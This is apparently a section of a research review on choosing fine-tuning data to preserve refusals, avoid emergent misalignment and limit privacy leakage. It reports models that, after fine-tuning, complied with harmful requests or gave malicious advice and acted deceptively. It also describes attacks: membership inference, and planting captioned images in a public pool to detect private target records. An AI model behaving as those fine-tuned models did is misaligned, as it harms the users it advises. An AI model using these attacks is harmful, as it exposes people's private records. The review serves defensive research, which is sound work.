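*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) provides the main evidence against relying on selection. It tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests after the developer fine-tunes it only on the examples that conflict least with refusal. The experiments used the released Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two versions with extra training on safety examples, one on 256 and the other on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning on the selected examples, the released model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of a set of harmful requests, and the other two gave none.

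Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples. They chose the examples at random or took the least conflicting ones under one of two published rankings, the first based on gradient similarity to harmful examples and the second on outlier detection. The figures are again percentages of unsafe answers.

| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflicting, by similarity | Least conflicting, by outlier detection |
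|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Selection by gradient similarity lowered the rate by 9 to 29 points, but never to below 52%. Outlier detection helped in two cases and did worse than random selection in the third. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples worsen the damage, but that ordinary fine-tuning does substantial damage without them.

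A little calculus helps to explain how this can happen. Let $F$ now be the average loss on a set of refusals, and extend the one-step estimate by one term:

$$F(\theta') - F(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla F, \nabla L(z)\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} H_F\, \nabla L(z)$$

$H_F$ is the Hessian of $F$. A model that already refuses reliably is close to a minimum of $F$, where the gradient $\nabla F$ is nearly zero, so the first term is small for every example. The second term cannot be negative near a minimum, so training on almost anything raises the loss on refusals, and raises it faster where $F$ curves sharply. Choosing examples with good influence scores does not prevent this, because the score includes only the first term.

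Measurements by Guo and colleagues are consistent with this. They estimated how sharply the model's refusals depend on its parameters. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, this sharpness had grown 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for words of refusal over words of compliance. The fine-tuned model apparently still detected harmful requests, but this no longer led it to refuse. If the damage is concentrated at the end of the network, that may also be why SimpleLoRIF can work with gradients from the last four blocks.

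The 52% figure may not be a general floor. As Guo and colleagues describe it, their similarity ranking compares examples only with harmful ones, and He and colleagues had found that kind of one-sided score unreliable. The experiment therefore does not test the harm contrast, which did much better on Llama 2.

The training was also harsh enough to damage the model's general knowledge. Five passes over 100 random everyday instructions, with all parameters updated, cut the released model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. A developer who saw that drop would probably change the training settings before worrying about the data.

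Changing the training recipe helped more than selecting data. With LoRA adapters instead of full fine-tuning, the released model answered only 2.4% of the harmful requests unsafely after 100 random examples, and its MMLU score was 68.2. The protection faded with more data. After 5,000 examples the unsafe rate was 44.8%, compared with 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the result depends heavily on the model. Qi and colleagues likewise found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals.

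Repairing the model afterwards was easier still. Guo and colleagues brought the rate back to 0% with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Qi and colleagues got far worse results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, even when they mixed as many as 1,000 refusals into Alpaca. The models and tests differ, but the order of training may also matter, since Guo and colleagues added the safety examples last, when no further ordinary training could undo their effect.

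A developer can try both measures in an afternoon, without computing influence scores, and then check whether filtering the pool lowers the rate further. The repaired model also needs a test on harmless requests. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with exam questions, which would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests too.

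## Finding the examples behind broad harmful traits

Weaker refusals do harm only when someone makes a harmful request, but fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. If the training examples show one narrow kind of bad behaviour, the model may start behaving badly on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Reddy and colleagues recount that Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts had requested for teaching purposes.

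One possible explanation, which Paulo and colleagues cite, is that the model already represents something like an evil character from its earlier training. Strengthening that character lowers the loss on bad examples, and the model then also answers questions about marriage or medicine as that character.

The examples behind a broad harmful trait are hard to find because the target set and the candidate pool have no subject in common. The target set might contain questions about revenge or ruling the world, while the pool contains Python functions, so matching words or topics doesn't help. A content filter can detect insecure code, but if the whole pool is insecure code, the filter can't easily be used to identify which examples do most to spread the bad behaviour beyond code. Gradients might be used to identify them, because two texts on unrelated subjects can still move the model's parameters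 in the same direction during training.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI tested this on three sets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples from each set, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned.

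They scored the training examples using the judge-weighted target, removed a fifth of them and retrained. Each condition had 12 training runs, covering four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labels all the bad advice unsafe, so they used its confidence in that label. These are the approximate results for career advice:

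| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | 47% |

The influence scores clearly measured a real effect. Dataset size doesn't explain the differences, because repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant barely changed the results. An example's length or training loss predicted little. But the filter was a poor remedy, because after Paulo and colleagues removed 1,180 of the worst examples, the model they trained still gave misaligned answers two times in five.

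Removing bad advice from the training data may make the model worse, because the least influential examples appear to dilute the others. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of it, and adding more examples then lowered the rate. At this size, the rate depended heavily on which examples were chosen, with one selection giving up to 60% and another only 20%. A developer who shrinks a contaminated pool without knowing which examples matter could therefore end up with a more harmful model.

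The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score into ten equal bands and trained separate models on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential band raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. Across the bands in between, the rate generally fell as influence decreased, though not at every step.

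Part of the effect may arise because some examples train the model more strongly to give bad advice. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential fifth, the model's misalignment within the subject of the training data also fell, from about 95% to slightly below 80%. A high score can therefore mean that an example strongly reinforces the narrow behaviour, that it makes the behaviour spread to other subjects, or both. To keep the narrow behaviour without the broad one, a developer would need to separate these two effects. Subtracting the gradient of the narrow behaviour from the target might help, much as the harm contrast subtracts the gradient of refusals.

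Ten models from the Qwen and Llama families also became misaligned. As with OLMo, removing the most influential fifth of the examples gave a lower rate of misalignment in every model than removing the least influential fifth. The gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo, and scores computed on one model generally worked less well for training another.

### Why a good classifier can be a poor ranker

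One of the most influential career examples is advice to a mobile developer to wait for NASA to invite them to become a lead scientist. One of the least influential is a recommendation that a software engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course in Scrum, a way of organising software projects. This advice is useless to that engineer, but a careless human adviser might have given it.

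Paulo and colleagues tested whether such differences explained the scores. They had a language model grade each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. They say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

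In another test, they mixed equal amounts of good and bad career advice. They used AUC to measure how well each score separated the two. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. WildGuard reached 0.9998 and the influence scores reached 0.9171, but removing data by influence lowered the misalignment rate slightly more than removing it by WildGuard score.

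This is possible because AUC doesn't depend on the order of the bad examples among themselves. Suppose a pool has four good examples and four bad ones, and the bad ones add 10, 6, 2 and 1 units of misalignment. A classifier that ranks all four bad examples above the good ones has an AUC of 1, even if it puts the 1-unit example first. An influence ranking that orders the bad examples correctly but puts one good example between the 6 and the 2 has an AUC of 0.875. If the developer can remove only one example, using the classifier removes 1 unit and using the influence ranking removes 10. If the developer can remove four, using the classifier removes all 19 units, while using the influence ranking removes 18 units and one good example.

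The appendix on the mixed dataset shows that influence had only a small advantage. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the fifth of the examples with the lowest influence, or on the fifth that WildGuard considered safest, the model did not become misaligned at all. WildGuard's selections contained only bad advice at one end of its ranking and only good advice at the other, as intended, while 96% of the examples selected by influence were of the intended kind. When a pool contains both good and bad advice, most of the effect of selection comes from separating the two.

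A developer who wants to remove every bad example should therefore use the classifier. If the influence scores of good and bad advice formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.917 would mean that removing the higher-scoring half of the pool left about one in six of the bad examples behind. Influence is more useful when everything in the pool is bad or the budget is too small to remove all the bad examples. Even then, WildGuard may be a weak baseline. Nobody calibrated its confidence to rank degrees of bad career advice, and Paulo and colleagues expect that better harmfulness scores exist.

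### The trait itself as the target

A sampled answer has a subject and a vocabulary as well as a trait, and an influence score can reflect any of them. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When they traced the answer with ordinary influence functions, the top-scoring groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. The top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when they instead used an internal "evil" direction as the target, a method they call Concept Influence.

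That is a single answer, but they also compared the methods by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was benign. A judge then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Concept Influence filtered the data better than ordinary influence functions for both traits. But for sycophancy in Qwen, the activation score that compares each training response with the model's own did better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this comparison helps because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so many sycophantic examples would teach it nothing new.

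Qwen had an evil score of about 1 when trained on the full insecure-code mixture, and about ten times that when trained on a subset with high influence scores. A developer who tests only a model trained on the full dataset might reasonably judge the data safe, then select part of it for another purpose and accidentally concentrate the harmful examples. The result also depends on the model, since the same code did not make Llama misaligned at all.

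Results on these datasets do not show that a trait direction is better than a content classifier. Half of each dataset was benign, so a method could do well just by separating that half from the harmful half, as WildGuard did with the mixed career advice. Kowal and colleagues did not include a classifier in the comparison.

They also tried the scores on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the simplest activation score ranked safest also gave a conversation score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging because nobody had planted the harmful data. But the evil score was only 2.3 out of 100 without filtering, so the filter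 had little harm to prevent.

### Linking insecure code to unrelated harm

Reddy and colleagues tested whether they could use gradients to find the original connection, from insecure code to harmful answers on other subjects. They used 6,000 insecure programming examples, 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral). They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored each programming example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

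The AUC for separating insecure from secure code was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. For Qwen, the insecure example scored higher in about 60 of every 100 random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, which is not much better than guessing. The Mistral result is much stronger, but it depends on the model already being misaligned. Before the fine-tuning on insecure code, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so a developer who scored this pool before training on it would have learned almost nothing.

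Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection appears only once a model has become misaligned. But part of the change may have arisen simply because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could make the two sets of gradients differ for reasons unrelated to harmful answers. Testing on insecure examples that the models had never seen would help to settle this.

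When the harmful answers came from a different model than the one scoring the examples, the result depended on which model had which role. With Mistral scoring and Qwen's answers as the target, the AUC was still 0.832. With Qwen scoring and Mistral's answers as the target, it fell to 0.247, meaning the secure example scored higher than the insecure one in about three out of four pairs. A filter that removed the highest-scoring examples would have deleted mostly secure code.

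This test shows that gradients can separate the two kinds of code. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain any models in it, so it does not show that removing the highest-scoring examples would prevent the harmful answers. As the mixed career advice showed, the method with the better AUC does not always make the better filter.

### Tracing a fault in real preference data

Researchers created all the bad-advice and insecure-code datasets on purpose. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model. The model refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. After further training with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, it sometimes complied if the request came with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Of its answers to 120 such prompts, 7.6% were harmful.

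They found the fault without choosing a target in advance. They measured how DPO had changed the model's answers to a sample of ordinary prompts, representing each change as a direction in the model's activations. They represented the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of training pairs the same way, then grouped prompts and pairs that had similar directions. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as longer greetings and more bold type. Another group linked harmful answers to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

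The harmful behaviour was therefore in the training data, so this is not emergent misalignment in the strict sense. It is still a useful comparison because Xiao and Aranguri ranked the whole dataset with three scores and retrained the model on the results. The activation score compared the direction of each training pair with the average direction from harmless to harmful answers over 150 prompts. The gradient score was LESS, adapted to preference pairs. For the third score, a language model judged how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one.

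The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after they removed the highest-scoring pairs or switched the preferred and rejected answers in them. The costs are their estimates for ranking the whole dataset.

| Score | Cost (US dollars) | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Activation | 30 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
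| Gradient | 320 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Judge | 500 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The activation score worked best with 30,000 pairs. Removing those pairs lowered the rate by 63%, and switching them lowered it by 78%. Some of the 78% may not come from choosing the right pairs, because switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by 35%. Switching also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 72.5% to about 68%, and accuracy fell by about as much with random pairs. Removing pairs left it unchanged.

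The judge did best with the smallest budget, where removing 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the dataset, gave a 54% reduction. This makes sense if the most harmful pairs are openly harmful. However, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little, because the rate after random removal varied from 6.7% to 8.2%, and the published margins of error cover differences between prompts, not between training runs.

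Xiao and Aranguri also used the rankings to trace the bad pairs to their sources. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and some wrote more than their share of the preferred answers in the highest-scoring pairs. When they used a variant of the activation score to identify the four most over-represented models and removed every pair with an answer from any of them, the harmful rate fell to 1.2%. This removed at least a quarter of the dataset but did not lower GSM8K accuracy. A developer who knows where each example came from can therefore check whole sources before ranking individual examples.

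### Cost, and why the scores disagree

Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on 1,000 examples, and activation scores were by far the fastest. Using the response's activation alone took 57 seconds, and comparing each response with the model's own response took 142. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

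The compute needed to score examples with gradients varies widely, though. Xiao and Aranguri needed 128 hours on an H100 processor to score their pairs with LESS. Reddy and colleagues scored more than twice as many examples of Tulu 3 in about eight processor-hours, using a much smaller model and only its last four blocks. At the hourly price Xiao and Aranguri assume, those eight hours would cost about 20 dollars, less than computing their activation score. It is unclear whether the same shortcuts would work for a broad trait, since the insecure-code results depended so much on the scoring model.

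The 30 dollars for the activation score also excludes the cost of finding the direction. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts, sampled 100 answers to each with and without the harmless instruction, from the model before and after DPO, and had a judge rate them. If they drew 100 answers in each of these four conditions, that is 3.2 million ratings, about four times as many as judging every answer in the dataset would take. A smaller search might have been enough, and the direction can be reused, but for a single dataset the activation score may not be the cheapest option.

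The methods also rank training examples differently. On three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37 to 0.45. Scores based on the trait direction were more similar to one another than activation scores were to influence function scores. The choice of target therefore seems to affect the ranking at least as much as the choice between gradients and activations.

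Activation scores are less reliable when the training data is far from the trait, as with the mathematics mistakes. They often did better than influence functions for opinions and medical advice, where a harmful response looks much like the evil behaviour in the test. The OLMo preference pairs contained the harmful behaviour itself, which suits an activation score. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity did badly with 30,000 pairs because it becomes noisy for pairs that are less like the target. This is plausible, but a single poor training run could produce the same pattern.

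A developer who suspects that the bad behaviour is visible in the pool should start with a judge or classifier. An activation score is a good early warning because it needs a description of the trait but no trial run on the pool. Gradient scores are worth the extra work when the data and the trait concern different subjects, or when the judge gives every candidate nearly the same grade. They probably need a trial model that already misbehaves, ideally of the same kind as the one the developer plans to train.

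## Selecting data to limit privacy leakage

A developer who fine-tunes on sensitive data can expose people whose records never enter the training set. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to draft follow-up plans. It uses some patients' discharge letters as the target set that guides selection, trains on letters it selects from other patients, and rejects many more. Patients in all three groups may want their involvement kept secret, and a measure that protects one group can leave the others exposed.

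### How a model leaks the records it trained on

A model has memorised a record if its output on that record depends heavily on having trained on it. An outsider can exploit this by extraction, getting the model to write out the text, for instance by supplying the words that come just before a patient's name. Membership inference is a weaker attack that only tries to tell whether a given record was in the data. It can still be damaging if the data is a list of people with one disease, because membership then reveals a person's diagnosis.

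The standard membership test trains many "shadow models", some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model's output resembles more. Researchers usually report the share of members an attack identifies when it mislabels only a small share of non-members, often 1%. At a 1% false-positive rate, random guessing would also identify 1% of members.

A fine-tuned model can leak personal details that appear in its training prompts, even if they never appear in the responses it learns to write. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries, with names in the prompts but not in the responses. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning by giving it the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names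 correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, though both counts cover only 15 different names. For Llama 3.1 8B the count fell from 83 to 48, so fine-tuning does not always make this kind of leak worse.

Names in prompts are awkward for a selector, because the usual training loss counts only the tokens of the response. Self-influence, the squared length of that loss's gradient, therefore doesn't measure how well the model learns a name in the prompt. A developer who has marked the names could make them the target instead. If $c_i$ is the text before name $n_i$ in record $z_i$, then

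$$F_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(n_i \mid c_i), \qquad s(z_i) = \langle \nabla F_i,\, \nabla L(z_i)\rangle$$

The developer should drop a record with a positive score, or delete the name from it.

### Scoring records by how much the model memorises

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measure memorisation without needing to know which words are sensitive. They split the data at random into two halves and fine-tune a model on each. For every token $x_t$ in one half, they compare the model that trained on it with the model that did not:

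$$\text{TRA}_t = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Both models learn how people write phone numbers, so comparing their probabilities cancels that out and leaves what they learned about a particular number. If the first model gives each of the number's ten tokens a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives each 0.1, the first model is about a billion times more likely to write the whole number.

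Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used this and other scores to find out when models memorise student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. Memorisation kept growing after validation loss reached its minimum, until training had lasted roughly ten times as long as it took to reach that point. It was also greater with smaller datasets and higher learning rates. Stopping training at the minimum prevented much of it, but helped least with rare details that are hard to predict, because validation loss mostly reflects the rest of the text.

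A developer who keeps only 5% of a pool protects most of the people in the other 95%, but the model may memorise more about the people in the 5% because the dataset is smaller.

A selector could subtract a penalty from each example's usefulness score:

$$s'(z) = s(z) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \text{TRA}(z) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $\text{TRA}(z)$ averages over the tokens of $z$, $\epsilon$ is the amount of memorisation the developer tolerates and $\lambda$ sets the price of exceeding it. Scoring the pool would take two training runs, each on half of it. If names or numbers are marked, the average should cover only those tokens, since a long essay would otherwise hide a short phone number.

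Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead apply their penalty during training, separately to each token. Once a token's advantage passes the threshold, the penalty weakens, cancels or reverses the training signal for that token and leaves the rest of the example alone. They report that this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. A selector can only keep or drop the whole essay, even though the private part is only ten digits.

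### Near-duplicates

The near-duplicates that fall under a cap on self-influence can be much easier to extract than unique records. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 unique question-answer pairs and 100 further pairs, each in five versions that differed by a word or so in the answer. They gave the models each question and measured how closely the generated answer matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Records with near-duplicates had a lower average self-influence than unique records (0.495 versus 1.410) but a higher match (0.363 versus 0.070).

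Comparing models trained on two halves of the data has the same weakness. If a random split puts copies of a record in both halves, both models learn it and the difference between them on that record mostly disappears. Five copies all land in the same half only one time in 16, so the developer has to group near-duplicates before splitting.

Meeus and colleagues suggest finding such groups by dividing the largest influence on a record by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates, since a copy influences a record almost as much as the record influences itself. They also used the ratio to find near-identical pictures in a standard image dataset. They trained 1,000 models to estimate influence, so a developer with a large pool would have to use gradient similarity instead, or compare the texts.

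Szep and colleagues seem to disagree with Meeus and colleagues about how repetition affects leakage. In Szep and colleagues' hospital data, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. But they counted every occurrence of a name, including those in document headers, which the model memorised only at a learning rate ten times higher. Meeus and colleagues instead repeated nearly the same answer after the same question. The number of copies of a whole record is probably a much better sign of leakage risk than how often a surname occurs.

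### Tracing a leak to its source

Liu and Yang tested their method for tracing leaks on invented people, so they knew the right answer. They trained models on short biographies and on questions about birth dates, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. When a model correctly answered a question it hadn't trained on, they checked whether the biography their method scored highest belonged to the right person.

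To reduce the weight of tokens with large gradients, they scale the gradient of every token to length one before adding the gradients up. With $F$ as the loss on the leaked text and $g_j$ as the gradient of token $j$, the score is

$$s(z) = \Big\langle \nabla F,\ \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big\rangle, \qquad u = \sum_j \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

Suppose a biography has two tokens with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the leaked phone number has gradient (0, 1). The ordinary cosine similarity between the biography and the phone number is only 0.10, because the first token's gradient is much larger than the second's. The adjusted score is 0.71.

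With GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), the adjusted score found the right biography for 95.6% of leaks, compared with 21.9% for the best existing method. With Qwen 1.5 (1.8 billion parameters), it found 78.8%. Accuracy fell to 50.0% for GPT-2 and 13.3% for Qwen when the model had to reason, for instance to work out a birth date from the name of a festival.

The lower figures may partly reflect errors in the answer key. Liu and Yang also retrained models without individual biographies. For copied details, leaving out the person's own biography always had the largest effect on the leaked answer, but for correctly reasoned details it did so only 13% of the time. Removing the obvious source may therefore do little to stop the model from leaking a detail it can infer from several records. Even for copied details, Liu and Yang tested how well the score finds a source but not whether filtering a whole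 pool by that score reduces leakage.

### Why removing exposed records can disappoint

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested the removal of exposed training examples with image classifiers. The researchers trained 200,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled pictures, to measure how easily a membership attack could tell whether each picture had been used in training. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and repeated the experiment.

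At a false accusation rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 pictures that were later kept. If removing the other pictures had changed nothing else, the attack would still have found 0.1% of those 45,000 after retraining. Instead it found 0.6%, so removal was about six times less effective than expected, because pictures that had been safe became exposed.

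Carlini and colleagues ruled out noise as the cause, because two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical exposure scores. They also ruled out the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random pictures left the attack as effective as before. The effect persisted after they deleted duplicates. They think that removing the oddest pictures makes the next oddest ones outliers. Removing pictures in smaller batches and rescoring each time didn't make much difference.

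The result is a reason for caution with language models, though it may not apply equally to every kind of secret. Phone numbers are arbitrary, so deleting one probably doesn't make another harder to predict, but deleting one of two case reports about a rare disease might well leave the other more exposed. Removal also did some good in Carlini and colleagues' experiment, where the rate still fell by more than half.

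There is little direct evidence for privacy as a selection target in language-model fine-tuning, because none of these experiments selects fine-tuning data by a privacy score, trains a language model on the selection and measures how much less it leaks. Carlini and colleagues removed records and retrained, but they used image classifiers. Meeus and colleagues and Liu and Yang scored records for language models but didn't use the scores to filter a pool. Szep and colleagues and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues changed how the model trains or repaired it afterwards. For now, a developer has better grounds for removing near-duplicates, deleting names that the task doesn't need and stopping training early than for ranking a pool by self-influence. A test of such a ranking should compare it with random removal and attack the records that remain, because the onion effect would expose those.

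### When the target set is private

Some developers use private records only to guide selection and train on public data alone. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) show in *Curation Leaks* that information about the private records can still leak. They used private image sets to select from 12.8 million captioned public images. Their attacker knows the public pool and the selection method, has a list of possible target records, and wants to know which ones the developer used.

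The easiest way for an attacker to identify target data is through the selection scores, which developers sometimes publish. One method scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest target image. The attacker computes that image's similarity to every record on a list of possible targets and looks for one that exactly matches the published score. Any record with a higher similarity can't have been in the target set. With 1,000 target images from CIFAR-10, the attack found 98.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

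The other method, TRAK, is closer to the gradient scores used for fine-tuning. It scores each public image by its average influence over the whole target set:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Phi(x)^{\top} G_t$$

where $G_t$ is the compressed gradient of target record $t$ and $\Phi(x)$ comes from the gradient of the public image. Averaging hides individuals in a large target set, where attacks did little better than guessing. With 1,000 targets, however, the attack found all of them.

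Linear algebra helps explain this, because each published score is a linear equation whose unknowns indicate which records contributed. The gradients had 32,768 entries, so the scores can supply up to that many independent equations, more than enough for 1,000 unknowns. Target sets for fine-tuning often have far fewer than 1,000 examples. LESS used between nine and 285 per benchmark, which would be well within the vulnerable range if the result also holds for text.

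The chosen subset leaks less than the scores because it shows only which images were selected. The attacker can still run the selection with every record on the list, see which images differ from the real subset, and discard the records that caused the differences. For the nearest-neighbour method, this recovered every target that affected the scores. Many targets had no effect because they were not the nearest neighbour of any public image. This was true of 98.3% of targets in a set of medical images and 34.2% in a set of everyday pictures.

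Attacking the trained model takes more preparation. The attacker plants images in the public pool that should be selected only if a particular private record is in the target set, and gives them odd captions, such as the word "ratatouille". If the trained model has learned to associate the images with their captions, the private record was probably in the target set. Five planted images left a detectable trace in a model trained on a million. With 100 satellite images as targets, the attack on nearest-neighbour selection identified up to 21.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Wahdany and colleagues partly inferred that figure. They confirmed separately that planted images leave a trace, then counted how often the selection would have picked them.

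In this case, removing the most exposed 5% of targets made the attack succeed more often. Those targets had been the nearest neighbours of 31.1% of the pool. After their removal, other targets took their place as nearest neighbours, and more than 80% of the remaining targets became more vulnerable.

### Records that the selector rejects

Being in the candidate pool can itself be a secret, for example if the pool consists of people who applied for credit or took an HIV test. In *CoLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the pool even if the developer did not select it for fine-tuning.

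Their main experiment tested nine selection methods on CIFAR-10. The attacker knows the method, runs it on many overlapping sets of images and counts how often it picks each image. This count is the membership score, assuming that a method tends to pick the same examples repeatedly. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing images in the selection pool, whether selected or rejected, from images outside it; 50% is equivalent to random guessing. The baseline is the shadow-model attack that Carlini and colleagues used.

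| Share of the pool kept | Repeated selection | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| 40% | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| 60% | 96.9 | 53.7 |
| 80% | 92.2 | 61.5 |

These numbers look alarming, but it is unclear what produces them. If images enter the pool at random, a score that uses no information from the developer's actual run can't do better than 50%, and the published formula uses only the attacker's own repeated selections. Some of the nine methods rely on a trained model's outputs, which might carry information about the real pool, but Li and colleagues don't isolate this effect. A good control would be to redraw the pool at random and check whether the same images still score highly.

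The language-model test has a clearer problem, which is that its score doesn't depend on the language model. Li and colleagues report an AUC above 80% for Pythia 160M, a small pre-trained model, but they computed it by clustering the texts with a separate embedding model. The score can therefore reflect only differences between the member and non-member texts themselves. A simple comparison of the words in the texts beat every attack that used Pythia's outputs, which suggests that such differences were present.

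A rejected record can hardly leak when the selection procedure is simple. If a fixed model scores every candidate independently and the developer keeps the best 10,000, deleting a rejected record changes neither the selected data nor the final model. A rejected record could still leak by another route, such as published scores or a scoring model trained on the pool. LESS trains its scoring model on a random 5% of the pool, most of which it later rejects, and *In2Core* trains its scoring model on the entire pool. The developer can close these routes by keeping the scores private and using a scoring model that has never trained on the pool.

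### What differential privacy covers and what it costs

A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies differential privacy with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Differential privacy limits the success of every membership attack, including ones not yet invented. The share of members an attack finds is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false accusation rate, plus $\delta$. At a false accusation rate of 1%, this cap is about 2.7% for $\varepsilon = 1$. For $\varepsilon = 5$ the cap exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee at that rate, though the noise may still defeat the attacks people actually try.

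Differentially private training protects training records by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length and adding noise at every step. On the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues found that the model produced names of patients in the data over 60% fewer times with this method, a larger reduction than with any other they tried. However, training was unstable and often needed larger batches and more time. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report a more serious drawback on their essays and clinical cases, where differential privacy removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

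**Target records.** Adding noise to the training steps does not protect the target records, because the leak happens during selection. Wahdany and colleagues instead added noise to the selection scores or to the average target gradient. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets identified by an attack on the scores, at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column is for a variant that compares each public image with the average target image.

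| $\varepsilon$ | Nearest target | Average gradient | Average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 33.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Comparing with an average image stopped the attack almost completely, even without added noise. This may be because each image has only 768 numbers, too few to solve for 1,000 unknowns, so a smaller target set could remove the protection.

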